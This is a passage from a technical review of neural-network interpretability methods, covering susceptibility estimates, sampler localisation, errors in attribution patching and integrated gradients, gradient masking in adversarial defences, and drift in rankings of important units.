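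Wang and colleagues applied the same method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers so that a language model can learn from the scores. Reward models often prefer long, heavily formatted answers. The RM-Bench benchmark measures this preference with easy, normal and hard sets. The better answer is the longer or more formatted one in the easy set and the plainer one in the hard set. The observables were the losses on the three sets, and the susceptibilities measured how each of 74,508 training pairs would affect those losses.

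The researchers reweighted the training pairs in a way predicted to raise the loss on the easy set and lower it on the other sets, then retrained the model. Averaged over five random seeds, accuracy on the hard set rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on the easy set fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. A simpler scheme that weighted the pairs only by length did much worse. The new weights also worked on models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters from the same family, without being recalculated.

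As a serious side effect, accuracy on harmless questions in the easy set, which a model should answer, fell by 44.1 percentage points. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further experiment.

The changes in the weights were too large for the experiment to be a clean test of a first-order theory. The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the roughly 5% of pairs that received negative weights. They also tuned the strength of the change by trying several values on the benchmark. The observables were losses of the whole model, so the experiment supports using susceptibilities to choose data but provides little evidence about components.

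Some data have a natural quantity to vary, so no second dataset is needed. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on 16 by 16 grids in which filled squares form a connected path from bottom to top. They varied the density of filled squares. When they restricted the susceptibility to squares that had to be filled for the path to exist, they found that it was larger at low densities. They predicted that the model would learn about paths faster from sparse grids, and confirmed this by retraining on sparser and denser grids.

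When the training data has no suitable quantity to vary, researchers create one by giving each input x a weight proportional to e^(hψ(x)), where ψ is any measurable property. In a model that simulated moving particles, the susceptibility changed sign around the time the model learned to handle collisions. The same method could test the effect of a shift towards brighter images or longer documents.

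### How far the sampler moves the weights

Susceptibility is supposed to describe the neighbourhood of the trained weights, but Ji, Wang and Sun found in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026) that the usual sampler leaves that neighbourhood in Pythia-1B. They studied estimates of the local learning coefficient, which measures how many directions in weight space the data constrain. They did not test susceptibilities, but both methods use the same kind of sampler, and the coefficient is calculated mainly from the average of the component-restricted loss.

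They tested five single components and the full model at four stages of training, and ran two chains in each of these 24 conditions. The task was to predict closing brackets. The table gives the median distance the weights moved, as a multiple of the typical (root-mean-square) size of a weight, and the number of chains that ended where the model's predictions were nearly unchanged. The last column gives the average loss on closing brackets when the sampler moved all the weights of the fully trained model. Before sampling, this loss was 1.38.

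| Sampler settings | Distance moved | Chains with predictions preserved | Loss on closing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard localisation (γ = 100), small steps | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard localisation (γ = 100), larger steps | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Very weak localisation | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Very strong localisation (γ = 1,000,000) | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

In the first row, the loss fell below its starting value. The sampler was in effect fine-tuning the model on the batch of text, so the trained weights were not at a minimum of that loss, although the theory assumes they are. Very strong localisation kept the weights in place, but then the draws depended almost entirely on the Gaussian penalty around w\* and very little on the gradient of the loss.

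Ji and colleagues also found signs that the chains had not settled. The average loss was still rising during the recorded draws in 90.5% of a larger set of runs with very weak localisation. The covariance formula requires draws from a settled posterior, and a stable reference state is also needed when the input distribution keeps changing.

It is unclear how much these problems affect the published susceptibilities. Baker and colleagues used a localisation strength of 300, which by itself would let each weight vary with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Whether that is small depends on the size of the model's weights. Gordon and colleagues used a version of the sampler that adjusts the step size for each weight, so it may move different distances. Anyone who estimates susceptibilities should measure and report both the distance the sampler moves and the change in predictions.

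### Does sampling add anything to curvature?

Ji and colleagues then restricted the draws to the region where predictions were preserved, and compared the results with a simpler calculation that used the Fisher information matrix with respect to the weights. This matrix captures the curvature of the loss near the trained weights, and computing it requires no sampler.

Inside the region, the two agreed almost perfectly. At one of the smallest distances tested, curvature predicted the average rise in the loss to within 0.04%. The differences a sampler measures beyond those due to curvature came mostly from leaving the region and followed a trend shared by all components, so they did not show what any one component does.

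Curvature was somewhat related to causal importance. For each of the model's 144 heads and feed-forward layers, Ji and colleagues compared changes in total curvature during training with changes in the effect of removing the component. The median correlation was 0.51, but it was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's removal effect with the median over all components, so most of the agreement again came from a trend shared across components. A more specific measure, the curvature of the predictions as a component's output is scaled up or down, had a correlation of 0.97 with the removal effect. This is unsurprising because the measure is close to a small-scale version of the output effect.

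The choice of units for the weights changed the results considerably. In the fully trained model, the learning-coefficient estimate had a rank correlation of 0.64 with removal effects on artificial bracket sequences and 0.16 on natural text. Those figures came from noise in proportion to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. With noise of the same absolute size everywhere, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.56. (The overall amount of noise also differed.)

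If the loss is quadratic near the trained weights, a component's susceptibility can also be calculated from curvature. Let H and H′ be the curvature matrices of the loss on the old and new data, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the sampled weights. Then

−Cov(φ_C, ΔL) = −½ tr(HΣ(H′ − H)Σ),

which is the many-weight version of the example above. It would make sense to calculate this first and use a sampler only if its results differ.

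The formula also implies that strong localisation damages susceptibilities less than it damages the learning coefficient. Even if Σ comes entirely from the Gaussian penalty, the covariance still reflects how the curvatures of the two losses compare. Plain Gaussian noise on the weights would be a sensible baseline for any susceptibility study, since it needs no gradients and is easier to control than SGLD.

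### Are responses to training changes reproducible?

Training is random, so two continuations from the same weights may respond very differently to the same change in the training data. If they do, a single predicted response is of little use. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, points out that the susceptibility framework doesn't measure this variation, because it averages over sampled weights and never continues the training.

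Truong measured reproducibility in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 97. The change was to triple weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, for 200 steps. Truong resumed training from each of 114 saved checkpoints three times with the change and three times without it. The two runs in each pair used the same batches, so they differed only in the change. The response was the difference in the logarithm of their test loss.

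Truong then calculated how much of the variance in responses came from differences between the saved stages, and how much came from differences between repeated continuations of the same stage. Differences between stages accounted for 93.4% of the variance after 500 steps, 59.4% after 1,000 and 53.1% after 2,000. The response was therefore a stable property of the network in the short term, but nearly half of the variance was noise after 2,000 steps.

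The study is only indirect evidence about susceptibilities, because it changed the optimiser rather than the data and measured the loss of the whole network. Some results from retraining are more direct. Wang and colleagues' improvement on the hard set was about twelve times its standard error over five seeds, so at least that response was reproducible.

Truong also found that fifteen measurements of the weights, activations and gradients helped predict how a network would respond relative to other stages of its own training. But they did not reliably identify stages in two separate training runs that would respond alike. Using the measurements seemed to improve matching between runs by 16.1%, but 30% of control tests with shuffled measurements did at least as well. A score that is informative within one training run may therefore be a poor basis for comparing separately trained networks.

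Truong's design could directly test rankings of components. An experimenter would continue training from the same saved weights in several pairs of runs, one run in each pair on the ordinary data and the other with slightly more code, using the same random choices within each pair. They would then measure how each head's component-restricted loss changed and compare the resulting ranking of heads with the one susceptibility predicts. The runs should be short, and the comparison is useful only if the changes differ more between heads than they do for the same head across repeated runs.

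## When nonlinearity makes linear estimates wrong

Gain, the linear mediated effect and attribution patching all extrapolate from a slope measured at one input to inputs some distance away. This can go wrong in four ways: a unit that was off may switch on, a saturated unit may show almost no slope, the gradient may change direction between the two inputs, or a defence may flatten the gradient without removing the weakness. A fix for one of these problems often doesn't help with another.

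### Units that switch on

In the three-unit example, the unit that carried the worst attack ranked last by gain because it was off. Attribution patching is less prone to this error because it uses the unit's displacement between two real runs, which already includes the effect of the unit switching on. It still doesn't account for any later ReLU that switches because this unit's activation changed.

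The accuracy of a linear estimate therefore depends on where in a neuron's calculation we read its activation. Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching in the language model Pythia-410M had a median error of 35.2% when they patched neurons before the activation function and 4.3% when they patched them after it. Kramár and colleagues also use the value after the activation function, because the output depends on it more linearly.

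### Saturated units

Small changes to a saturated unit's input hardly affect its output, because the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x back to 0 lowers the output by 1.

For weak signals, a slope near zero is the right answer, and a unit's connections can be misleading. Cessac and Sepulchre (2004), in *Stable resonances and signal propagation in a chaotic network of coupled units*, worked out how a weak signal travels through a network whose units repeatedly send each other tanh(gu), where u is a unit's total input. One unit's average response to a signal at another is a sum over all the paths between them, and each path contributes

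(product of the connection weights) × average of (product of the units' slopes).

A unit near saturation has a slope close to zero, so paths through it contribute little, however many connections it has. With g = 3.5, the slope is 3.5 at an input of 0 and about 0.013 at an input of 1. A connection of weight 0.1 from a unit with input 0 therefore passes on about 27 times as much as a connection of weight 1 from a unit with input 1. Cessac and Sepulchre argue that less connected units can then temporarily become hubs. This follows from the formula, but their simulation did not test it, because all eight of its units were connected to one another. The simulation did show that the response at a given frequency depended strongly on which unit sent the signal and which received it.

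The formula also averages the product of the slopes, not each slope separately. If two units on a path are each sensitive on half of the inputs, but never on the same input, the path transmits no change. So when we combine gain with the output's slope over a reference distribution, we should multiply the two for each input and then average the products.

An attack can change a unit's input enough to push the unit out of saturation. Suppose an attention head divides its weight between two tokens, so that the first token's weight is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. At a difference of 6, the weight is 0.998. If an attack reduces the difference to 0, the weight falls by 0.498 to 0.5, but a linear estimate from the gradient at 6 predicts a drop of only 0.015.

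### Gradients that turn

Many language models multiply two sums together in each hidden unit. For example, when p = 1 and q = −0.5, raising p lowers the output pq because q is negative. If a changed input raises both p and q by 1, q becomes positive, and raising p then increases the output. The gradient at the starting point predicts a rise of 0.5, but the output rises by 1.5. PGD recomputes its gradient after every step to account for such changes.

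### Hidden gradients

Some defences make gradients useless while leaving the network as easy to fool as before. Multiplying all the class scores of a trained classifier by 100 changes no predictions, so every adversarial example still works. But if the top class's score was 2 above its rival's, it is now 200 above, and the rival's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged and the classifier appears robust. Rounding the input to a few brightness levels has a similar effect, because the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, which also gives every later unit a gain of zero.

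Both cases are easy to fix once we know the cause. For the first, we can differentiate the gap between two class scores instead of the loss. For the second, we can compute gradients as if the rounding step passed its input through unchanged.

Attacks that use no gradients can reveal hidden gradients. Zhang and colleagues used two, SPSA and NAttack, which look for harmful directions by running the network on many randomly altered copies of an image. On an adversarially trained VGG-16, with an attack budget of 8/255, PGD reduced accuracy to 37.4%, NAttack to 42.6% and SPSA to 67.9%. If either gradient-free attack had beaten PGD, that would have been a clear sign of hidden gradients. Their failure to do so is weaker evidence that the gradients are not hidden, because these attacks may search less well. Gradient attacks with a different target are also worth trying, such as the attacks on individual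 units that beat PGD against Suri and Evans's penalised network.

### Where attribution patching's error comes from

For a smooth network, Taylor's theorem describes what attribution patching leaves out. If a patch moves a unit's activation from a to a + δ, then

f(a + δ) − f(a) = ∇f · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ.

The first term on the right is the attribution patching estimate. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the unit's activation, so ½ δᵀHδ is the error due to curvature at the starting point. The remainder Φ is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L bounds how fast H changes along the path. Halving the displacement δ therefore divides the curvature term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight.

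In June 2026, Zhang and Wang investigated whether this curvature comes from a neuron's own activation function or from everything after the neuron. In three models, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. A correction based on the activation function alone produced errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

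They conclude that the error comes mainly from the downstream network. That is plausible for attention heads, but their results for neurons suggest otherwise. If z is a neuron's sum and s(z) its activation, the chain rule gives

d²f/dz² = (df/ds) · s″(z) + (d²f/ds²) · s′(z)².

The first term is the local part of the curvature, and it includes the output's slope df/ds. The local correction that Zhang and Wang describe omits this slope and compares the curvature of an activation with the curvature of a log-probability. These are in different units, so the low correlation isn't surprising. If the error falls from 35.2% to 4.3% when the measurement starts after the activation function, that function probably causes most of the error for neurons.

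### Correcting for curvature

A Hessian-vector product lets the program compute the curvature term without building H, which has an entry for every pair of numbers in the activation. The program computes the gradient ∇f, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the result to get Hδ. It then takes the dot product of Hδ with δ to get δᵀHδ. The whole computation takes about three times as long as one ordinary backward pass.

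When the displacement is large, the curvature at the start may be a poor guide to the rest of the path. The multi-step version divides the path into K equal pieces and adds up a corrected estimate for each:

Σₖ [∇f(aₖ) · δ/K + ½ (δ/K)ᵀH(aₖ)(δ/K)],

where aₖ is the activation at the start of piece k. The limit on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². In the attention example, where the true drop was 0.498, the gradient predicted 0.015 and a single curvature correction raises this to only 0.059. Five steps give 0.488.

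Zhang and Wang tested both versions on several models. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column is for integrated gradients, which adds up plain gradients along the path.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
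|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing years | 7.41 | 0.62 | – | – |
| GPT-2, naming task | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming task | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | too slow |
| Pythia-410M, naming task | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual task | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |

The largest relative improvement, from 7.41% to 0.62%, is the most doubtful. The task requires patching a two-digit number as a single token, but Gemma splits these numbers into two tokens. Zhang and Wang give this as the reason for the blanks in that row, but they don't explain how they obtained the other two figures.

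In Pythia-410M, the patches moved the activations so far that a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Splitting the path brought the error only slightly below its original level. The remaining error is odd, because adding up gradients along one head's path should give that head's exact effect once the steps are fine enough. Yet the error of integrated gradients was 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35, so curvature is unlikely to explain most of the remaining error. The estimates and the exact measurements may differ in some other way, such as which token positions they cover, and the same could be true of the factual task.

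Patching a unit exactly takes one forward pass and has no error, so correcting the linear estimates is worthwhile only if one calculation corrects many units. Zhang and Wang describe computing a single Hessian-vector product for all components and using each component's share as its correction. But each share includes interactions with every other unit that changed. In the pq example, patching p alone involves no curvature, yet the shared calculation adds 0.5 to its estimate. Shared corrections are therefore better for shortlisting units than for replacing exact patches.

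### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to flag estimates that may be wrong. Their reliability score is

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇f · δ|,

the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. Despite its name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. If R is close to 1, curvature could double the estimate or cancel it.

An attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names shows how the reliability score can help. The head ranked 7th of 144 by its true effect of 0.765, but attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so low that most shortlists would leave it out. Its reliability score was 1.32. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

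As a general warning of bad estimates, the score is sensitive but not very precise. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its error was above 50%. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components, with a recall of 89% and a precision of 36%, or about 144 correct flags, 256 false alarms and 18 missed bad estimates per 1,000 components. In another test on the same model, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components, so the threshold needs checking for each new set of units.

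Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only the flagged components to save computation. Calculating R already requires the curvature term, which is the one-step correction, so the score saves computation only when the next step requires more computation, as exact patching does.

### Why curvature misses a ReLU

All of this assumes the output is smooth along the path. Zhang and Wang tested models with smooth activation functions, and their estimate of the limit on Φ held for 82% of the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Many image classifiers use ReLUs. A ReLU's graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it doesn't exist.

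Suppose an output depends on a unit's activation h through f = h − 5 · ReLU(h − 1.25), and a patch raises h from 1 to 1.5. The slope at h = 1 is 1, so attribution patching predicts that the output will rise by 0.5. The output actually falls by 0.75, because the ReLU switches on when h passes 1.25. The second derivative at h = 1 is zero, so the correction leaves the estimate with the wrong sign, and the reliability score is 0, the best possible.

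Splitting the path into K steps helps because some of the steps start beyond the corner. Five steps predict a fall of 0.5, and fifty predict a fall of 0.70. But the second-order terms are still zero, so the multi-step method only adds up gradients, and its error shrinks roughly as 1/K rather than 1/K².

Another option is to replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation while computing derivatives. The softplus function ln(1 + e^(βz))/β approaches a ReLU as β grows. For a ReLU whose sum z rises from −0.2 to 0.24, the true displacement is 0.24, but the ReLU's gradient and curvature both predict 0. With β = 10, the softplus gradient and curvature together predict 0.15, but with β = 100 they predict almost 0 because the softplus curves only in a narrow region around zero. However, a small β makes units look sensitive even if no permitted input could switch them on.

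### Integrated gradients and AtP\*

Integrated gradients is an older remedy for saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues designed it to score input numbers, and conductance, described earlier, extends it to hidden units. The score of input number i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dt, with the derivative taken at x′ + t(x − x′),

where x′ is a baseline input, such as a black image. As with conductance, the scores add up to the total change in the output, which provides a simple check on whether the steps are fine enough. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) between 0 and 2, where the right answer is 1, ten steps give 0.8 and a hundred give 0.98.

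Integrated gradients can therefore account for corners if its steps are small enough. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) shows that the method's scores for a ReLU network match its scores for softplus approximations of that network.

The scores still depend on the path. For example, if the output is the smaller of two inputs and the inputs change from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

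AtP\*, which Kramár and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes attribution patching in two ways. The first deals with saturated attention. A head computes its attention scores from vectors called queries and keys. Many of the components that attribution patching missed were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the attention weights. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the attention example, this would give the full drop of 0.498. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less computation than two forward passes.

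The second change, called GradDrop, deals with cancellation. Suppose a unit raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the decrease as 1.0, the total estimate is zero and the unit falls to the bottom of the ranking. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute estimates. When it blocks the layer responsible for the indirect effect, the estimate becomes 1.0. In a 12-layer network, the final score is about 0.09, still too low but no longer zero. GradDrop helps less when we average over many inputs, because the cancellations usually differ between inputs.

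Zhang and Wang report that their own version of AtP\* reduced the error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the one-step curvature correction reduced it to 1.0%. This was not a fair test of AtP\*, because they describe its GradDrop step as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, which is not how GradDrop works.

Kramár and colleagues also offer a way to estimate how much a ranking has missed. They patch random subsets of the components outside the top of the ranking, then compare the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. A statistical test turns these differences into an upper limit on the largest effect still missing. The method uses no gradients, so it works for ReLUs and for hidden gradients. However, it assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up, which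 may not hold when components interact.

Patching some components exactly can also correct the estimates for others. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* found that errors within one prompt often have the same sign. Its method divides components into eight groups by estimated effect, patches a small, equal number from each group exactly, and adds the median error of this sample to all the other estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same time was spent checking the largest estimates. The method also beat the curvature corrections and integrated gradients on the prompts where they were compared.

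The sample has to be representative. Using the median error of the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Carrying errors over from earlier prompts is also risky. It reduced the error of average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual task but raised it by 52% for Qwen2.5 on the naming task. In a ReLU network, correcting by the median may not help much. If most patches don't switch any later unit on or off, the median error is close to zero, and the estimates for the few units whose patches do switch one remain uncorrected.

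### How movement grows with the budget

If networks were linear, doubling the perturbation budget would double every displacement. Zhang and colleagues measured their ratio of displacement to clean activation, given earlier for a PGD budget of 8/255, at smaller budgets too. These are the values before the ReLU in two of VGG-16's convolutional layers, with the value that proportional growth from budget 1 would give at budget 8:

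| Network and layer | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 8 if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, layer 10 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 3.76 |
| Ordinary, layer 13 | 1.08 | 1.48 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 8.64 |
| Adversarially trained, layer 10 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Adversarially trained, layer 13 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

In the ordinary network, extrapolating from budget 1 overestimates the movement in layer 10 by a factor of three and in layer 13 by more than four. In the adversarially trained network, movement is much closer to proportional to the budget, especially up to budget 4. Rankings by gain are therefore likely to hold over a wider range of budgets in adversarially trained networks.

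Zhang and colleagues attribute the levelling off to layers that remove noise. A simpler explanation may be that the activations have little room left to move. Two unrelated draws from a bell curve centred on zero differ, on average, by 1.41 times their average size, so a ratio between 1 and 2 suggests that the attacked image's activations are already about as far from the original's as an unrelated image's would be.

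The attack also changes with the budget. PGD starts again at each budget, with steps about a third as large as the budget, and may find a different perturbation. It also optimizes for higher loss rather than for moving units. In the ordinary network, accuracy had already fallen to 20.6% at budget 2, so a larger budget mostly made wrong answers more confident. We can't use the table to separate nonlinearity in the network's response from a change in the attack's direction.

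### Testing where the linear estimate fails

A direct test is to plot each unit's predicted displacement against its actual displacement at several budgets:

1. Run the attack at the largest budget, such as 8/255, and keep the perturbation δ.
2. Scale it down to budgets of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. For each scale t, compare the prediction t∇h · δ with the actual displacement h(x + tδ) − h(x). The direction is now fixed, so any bend in the plot comes from the network.
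3. Run a new attack at each budget and make the same comparison. If these plots differ from the first set, the attack has changed direction.
4. Report the largest budget at which the two rankings of units still agree, for example with a rank correlation above 0.9, and list the units that depart from their predictions first.

The shape of a plot suggests the type of failure. A ReLU unit that stays at zero and then starts to move has switched on. A unit whose movement levels off has probably saturated, and if its movement reverses, its gradient has changed direction. If the predictions are zero for whole layers but even the smallest random noise moves their units, the network's gradients are probably hidden. The same plots work for attribution patching if the estimated effect of each patch replaces the predicted displacement and the exact effect replaces the actual displacement.

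## When the input distribution keeps changing

Most rankings average each unit's score over a reference distribution, so the order of the units can change when the input distribution changes, even if the scores were exact and the network stays the same.

Suppose a network receives two types of input, A and B. Unit 1 has a gain of 4 on type A and 0 on type B, while unit 2 has a gain of 2.5 on both. If a share p of the inputs is type A, the average gains are 4p and 2.5, so unit 1 ranks first only when p is above 62.5%. If p falls from 70% to 50%, unit 1's average gain falls from 2.8 to 2.0, and unit 2 becomes the top-ranked unit.

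If we store each type's scores separately, we can compute the ranking for any new mix without running the network again. This doesn't help if a third type appears, or if the inputs within a type change, for example because the photographs get darker.

Near the tipping point, the order can depend on which inputs happen to be sampled. If 65% of all inputs are of type A, unit 1 should rank first, by 2.6 to 2.5. But a random sample of 200 inputs will put unit 2 first about 21% of the time. With 2,000 inputs, this happens less than 1% of the time.

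### What linear response theory assumes

Linear response theory predicts how a weak push changes a system's average behaviour, and it usually assumes that the system's background behaviour is stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over time. Cessac (2019), in *Linear response in neuronal networks*, reviews the theory for networks whose voltages follow

V(t + 1) = J f(V(t)) + εS(t),

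where J holds the connection weights, f is a sigmoid, S is an outside stimulus and ε is its small strength. The average response at time t is then, to first order,

ε Σ χ(t − τ − 1) S(τ), summed over earlier times τ.

The kernel χ(k) is the Jacobian of k steps of the network, averaged over the network's activity without the stimulus. Because that activity is stationary, the kernel depends only on the number of steps k since the perturbation, so we can estimate it once and reuse it.

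The stimulus can vary. *Retinal processing* (2022) describes predicting the response to a moving object from correlations in spontaneous activity. But the background has to stay the same, and it doesn't if a language model's users gradually switch from English prose to source code. Cessac points out that a cell's response also depends on the activity around it. Linear response can also fail altogether near a bifurcation, where a tiny stimulus can switch the network to a different kind of behaviour.

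A kernel can go out of date when new inputs change how quickly a unit's state decays. If a unit keeps a fraction a = 0.9 of its state at each step, a push of 1 shrinks to 0.66 after four steps. If new inputs move the unit to a flatter part of its sigmoid and a falls to 0.5, the same push shrinks to 0.06, so the old kernel overestimates the response by a factor of about ten. A push that arrives two steps before the change shrinks to 0.9² × 0.5² = 0.20 after four steps, which neither the old kernel nor the new one predicts.

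A time-dependent kernel handles this by using both the time of the push and the time of the measurement. Lucarini (2026), in *Linear Response and Optimal Fingerprinting for Nonautonomous Systems*, derives one for systems that jump between a finite number of states. Let the matrix Mⱼ hold the jump probabilities at time j. There is generally no stationary distribution, but if the matrices steadily erase the effect of the starting state, there is a unique distribution νⱼ for each time. If a push changes Mⱼ by a small multiple of mⱼ, the first-order change in the distribution, dⱼ, follows

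dⱼ₊₁ = Mⱼdⱼ + mⱼνⱼ.

The first term carries forward the effects of earlier pushes, and the second adds the effect of the latest push on the distribution at that moment. Both M and ν can change between periods, so a response estimated in one period may not hold in the next. Lucarini tested the theory on a simple climate model with sunspot cycles and volcanic eruptions in the background, and the theory accurately predicted the effect of rising carbon dioxide on temperature. Estimating all these matrices would be much harder for a large neural network.

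Many networks can be analysed without kernels. For example, an image classifier with fixed weights processes each picture separately, so a change in its input distribution only changes the averages. Kernels matter when earlier inputs affect how the network processes later ones, as in recurrent networks, networks that update running normalisation statistics, and networks that are still being trained.

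### Responses that never die away

With continued training, there may be no finite response to measure. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, analysed a linear model with d weights, trained by stochastic gradient descent on N examples. They calculated R(τ), the fraction of a push to the weights that remains after training for a further time τ. Their susceptibility is the total area under R. (This is a property of the training process, unlike the susceptibility of a component discussed earlier.)

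Let α = d/N. When there are fewer weights than examples, R decays to zero and the susceptibility is

χ = α / (γ(1 − α)),

where γ is the share of examples in each training step. With γ = 0.5, it is 2 when α is 0.5 and 18 when α is 0.9. When there are more weights than examples, R levels off at (α − 1)/α, so the area is infinite and the susceptibility is undefined. For example, 1,000 examples constrain only half of the directions in a space of 2,000 weights. Training never corrects a push in the other directions, so on average half of the push remains forever.

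Regularisation makes the susceptibility finite by pulling every weight towards zero. With an ℓ2 penalty of strength λ, a push in an unconstrained direction shrinks as e^(−λτ), so these directions add (α − 1)/(αλ) to the susceptibility. For α = 2, this contribution is 50 when λ is 0.01 and 500 when λ is 0.001. The size of the susceptibility therefore mostly reflects the choice of penalty. The localisation penalty in the susceptibility estimator raises the same concern.

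Li and Goldenfeld studied a linear model, so their result may not hold exactly for deep networks. But deep networks also have many directions in weight space that the data hardly constrain, so their response to new data may also depend on their training history.

### Three sources of drift

A ranking can drift because the inputs change, because someone updates the normalisation statistics, or because someone trains the weights further. Each requires different measurements to be repeated:

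| What changed | What remains valid | What to recompute |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | All scores for individual old inputs | Averages and standard deviations; scores for the new inputs, including new attacks on them |
| Normalisation statistics | Gains and displacements before the first updated layer | Gains and displacements from that layer onwards; output and mediated effects of every unit; attacks |
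| Weights | Nothing that depends on the changed weights | Everything, including attacks, learned features and susceptibilities |

Normalisation is the easiest of these to overlook because the weights stay the same. Doubling a layer's stored standard deviation halves the gain of each unit it normalises. A change in the stored mean can also switch later ReLUs on or off. Units in earlier layers keep their gains, but their effects on the output change because their signals pass through the updated layer.

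If the network updates its statistics continuously, displacement also depends on when we measure it. Suppose each new batch replaces 10% of a stored mean, and a unit's average input suddenly rises by one standard deviation and stays there. At first the unit appears displaced by 1, but after ten batches the stored mean has moved 65% of the way to the new average, so the displacement is only 0.35.

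To find the source of drift, we can regularly run the current network on a fixed set of inputs. If the scores on this set stay the same but the ranking on live data changes, the change comes from the inputs. If the scores on the fixed set change, the network has changed, and we can find where by comparing its weights and stored statistics with a saved copy.

### Important units change during training

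Further training can replace most of the units on a list without changing what the network does. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) tracked the neurons that respond to 169 Python constructs, such as a "for" loop, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model OpenCoder trained on two trillion tokens. For each construct, Wilam listed the 5% of neurons (7,373 of 147,456) whose response to it most exceeded their response to the same token elsewhere, such as in comments.

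Two versions of the test prompts gave lists that differed by about 16% at the same checkpoint, which measures the noise. Near the end of training, lists from checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart (about 5% of the run) differed by 30 percentage points more than that, and none of the 169 lists settled.

Wilam then removed neurons and measured the loss for 16 constructs whose grammar largely determines the next token. At the end of training, removing the neurons on the current list raised the loss by 0.40 nats more than removing a random set of the same size. Removing those on the list made 4% of the way through training raised it by 0.14 nats more than a random set, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. The loss at these positions had stayed almost flat between those two points, so stable performance is poor evidence that an old list is still useful.

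Of the neurons that left a list, 57% later returned to it, compared with 17% of similar neurons that were also off the list at the time. Combining several recent lists might therefore work better than relying on the latest one.

Other studies found more stability in smaller groups of units. Wilam notes that *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found a few dozen important neurons that largely persisted. In the same study, however, none of the Pythia language models examined had the same three leading attention heads for subject–verb agreement at training steps 2,000 and 143,000. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that the five heads of an induction circuit kept their role when a 124-million-parameter model switched from one collection of web text to another. That was a mild change of data, and a switch to source code might have had a larger effect.

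None of these studies measured sensitivity to attacks, so they don't show how quickly a list of vulnerable units goes out of date.

### How much rankings vary without any drift

Before we attribute a changed ranking to drift, we need to know how much rankings vary by chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this kind of variation for connections between the components of language models. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact mediated effect across inputs was often about half its mean. For attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

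They conclude that circuits found from a limited sample may not be stable. Averaging over more inputs reduces the noise. If two units' scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of half its mean, about 800 inputs are enough to detect a 5% difference between their averages at two standard errors. If the standard deviation equals the mean, it takes about 3,200.

Méloux and colleagues then selected circuits from different versions of the data, using three models and three tasks. Overlap is again the number shared divided by the number in either:

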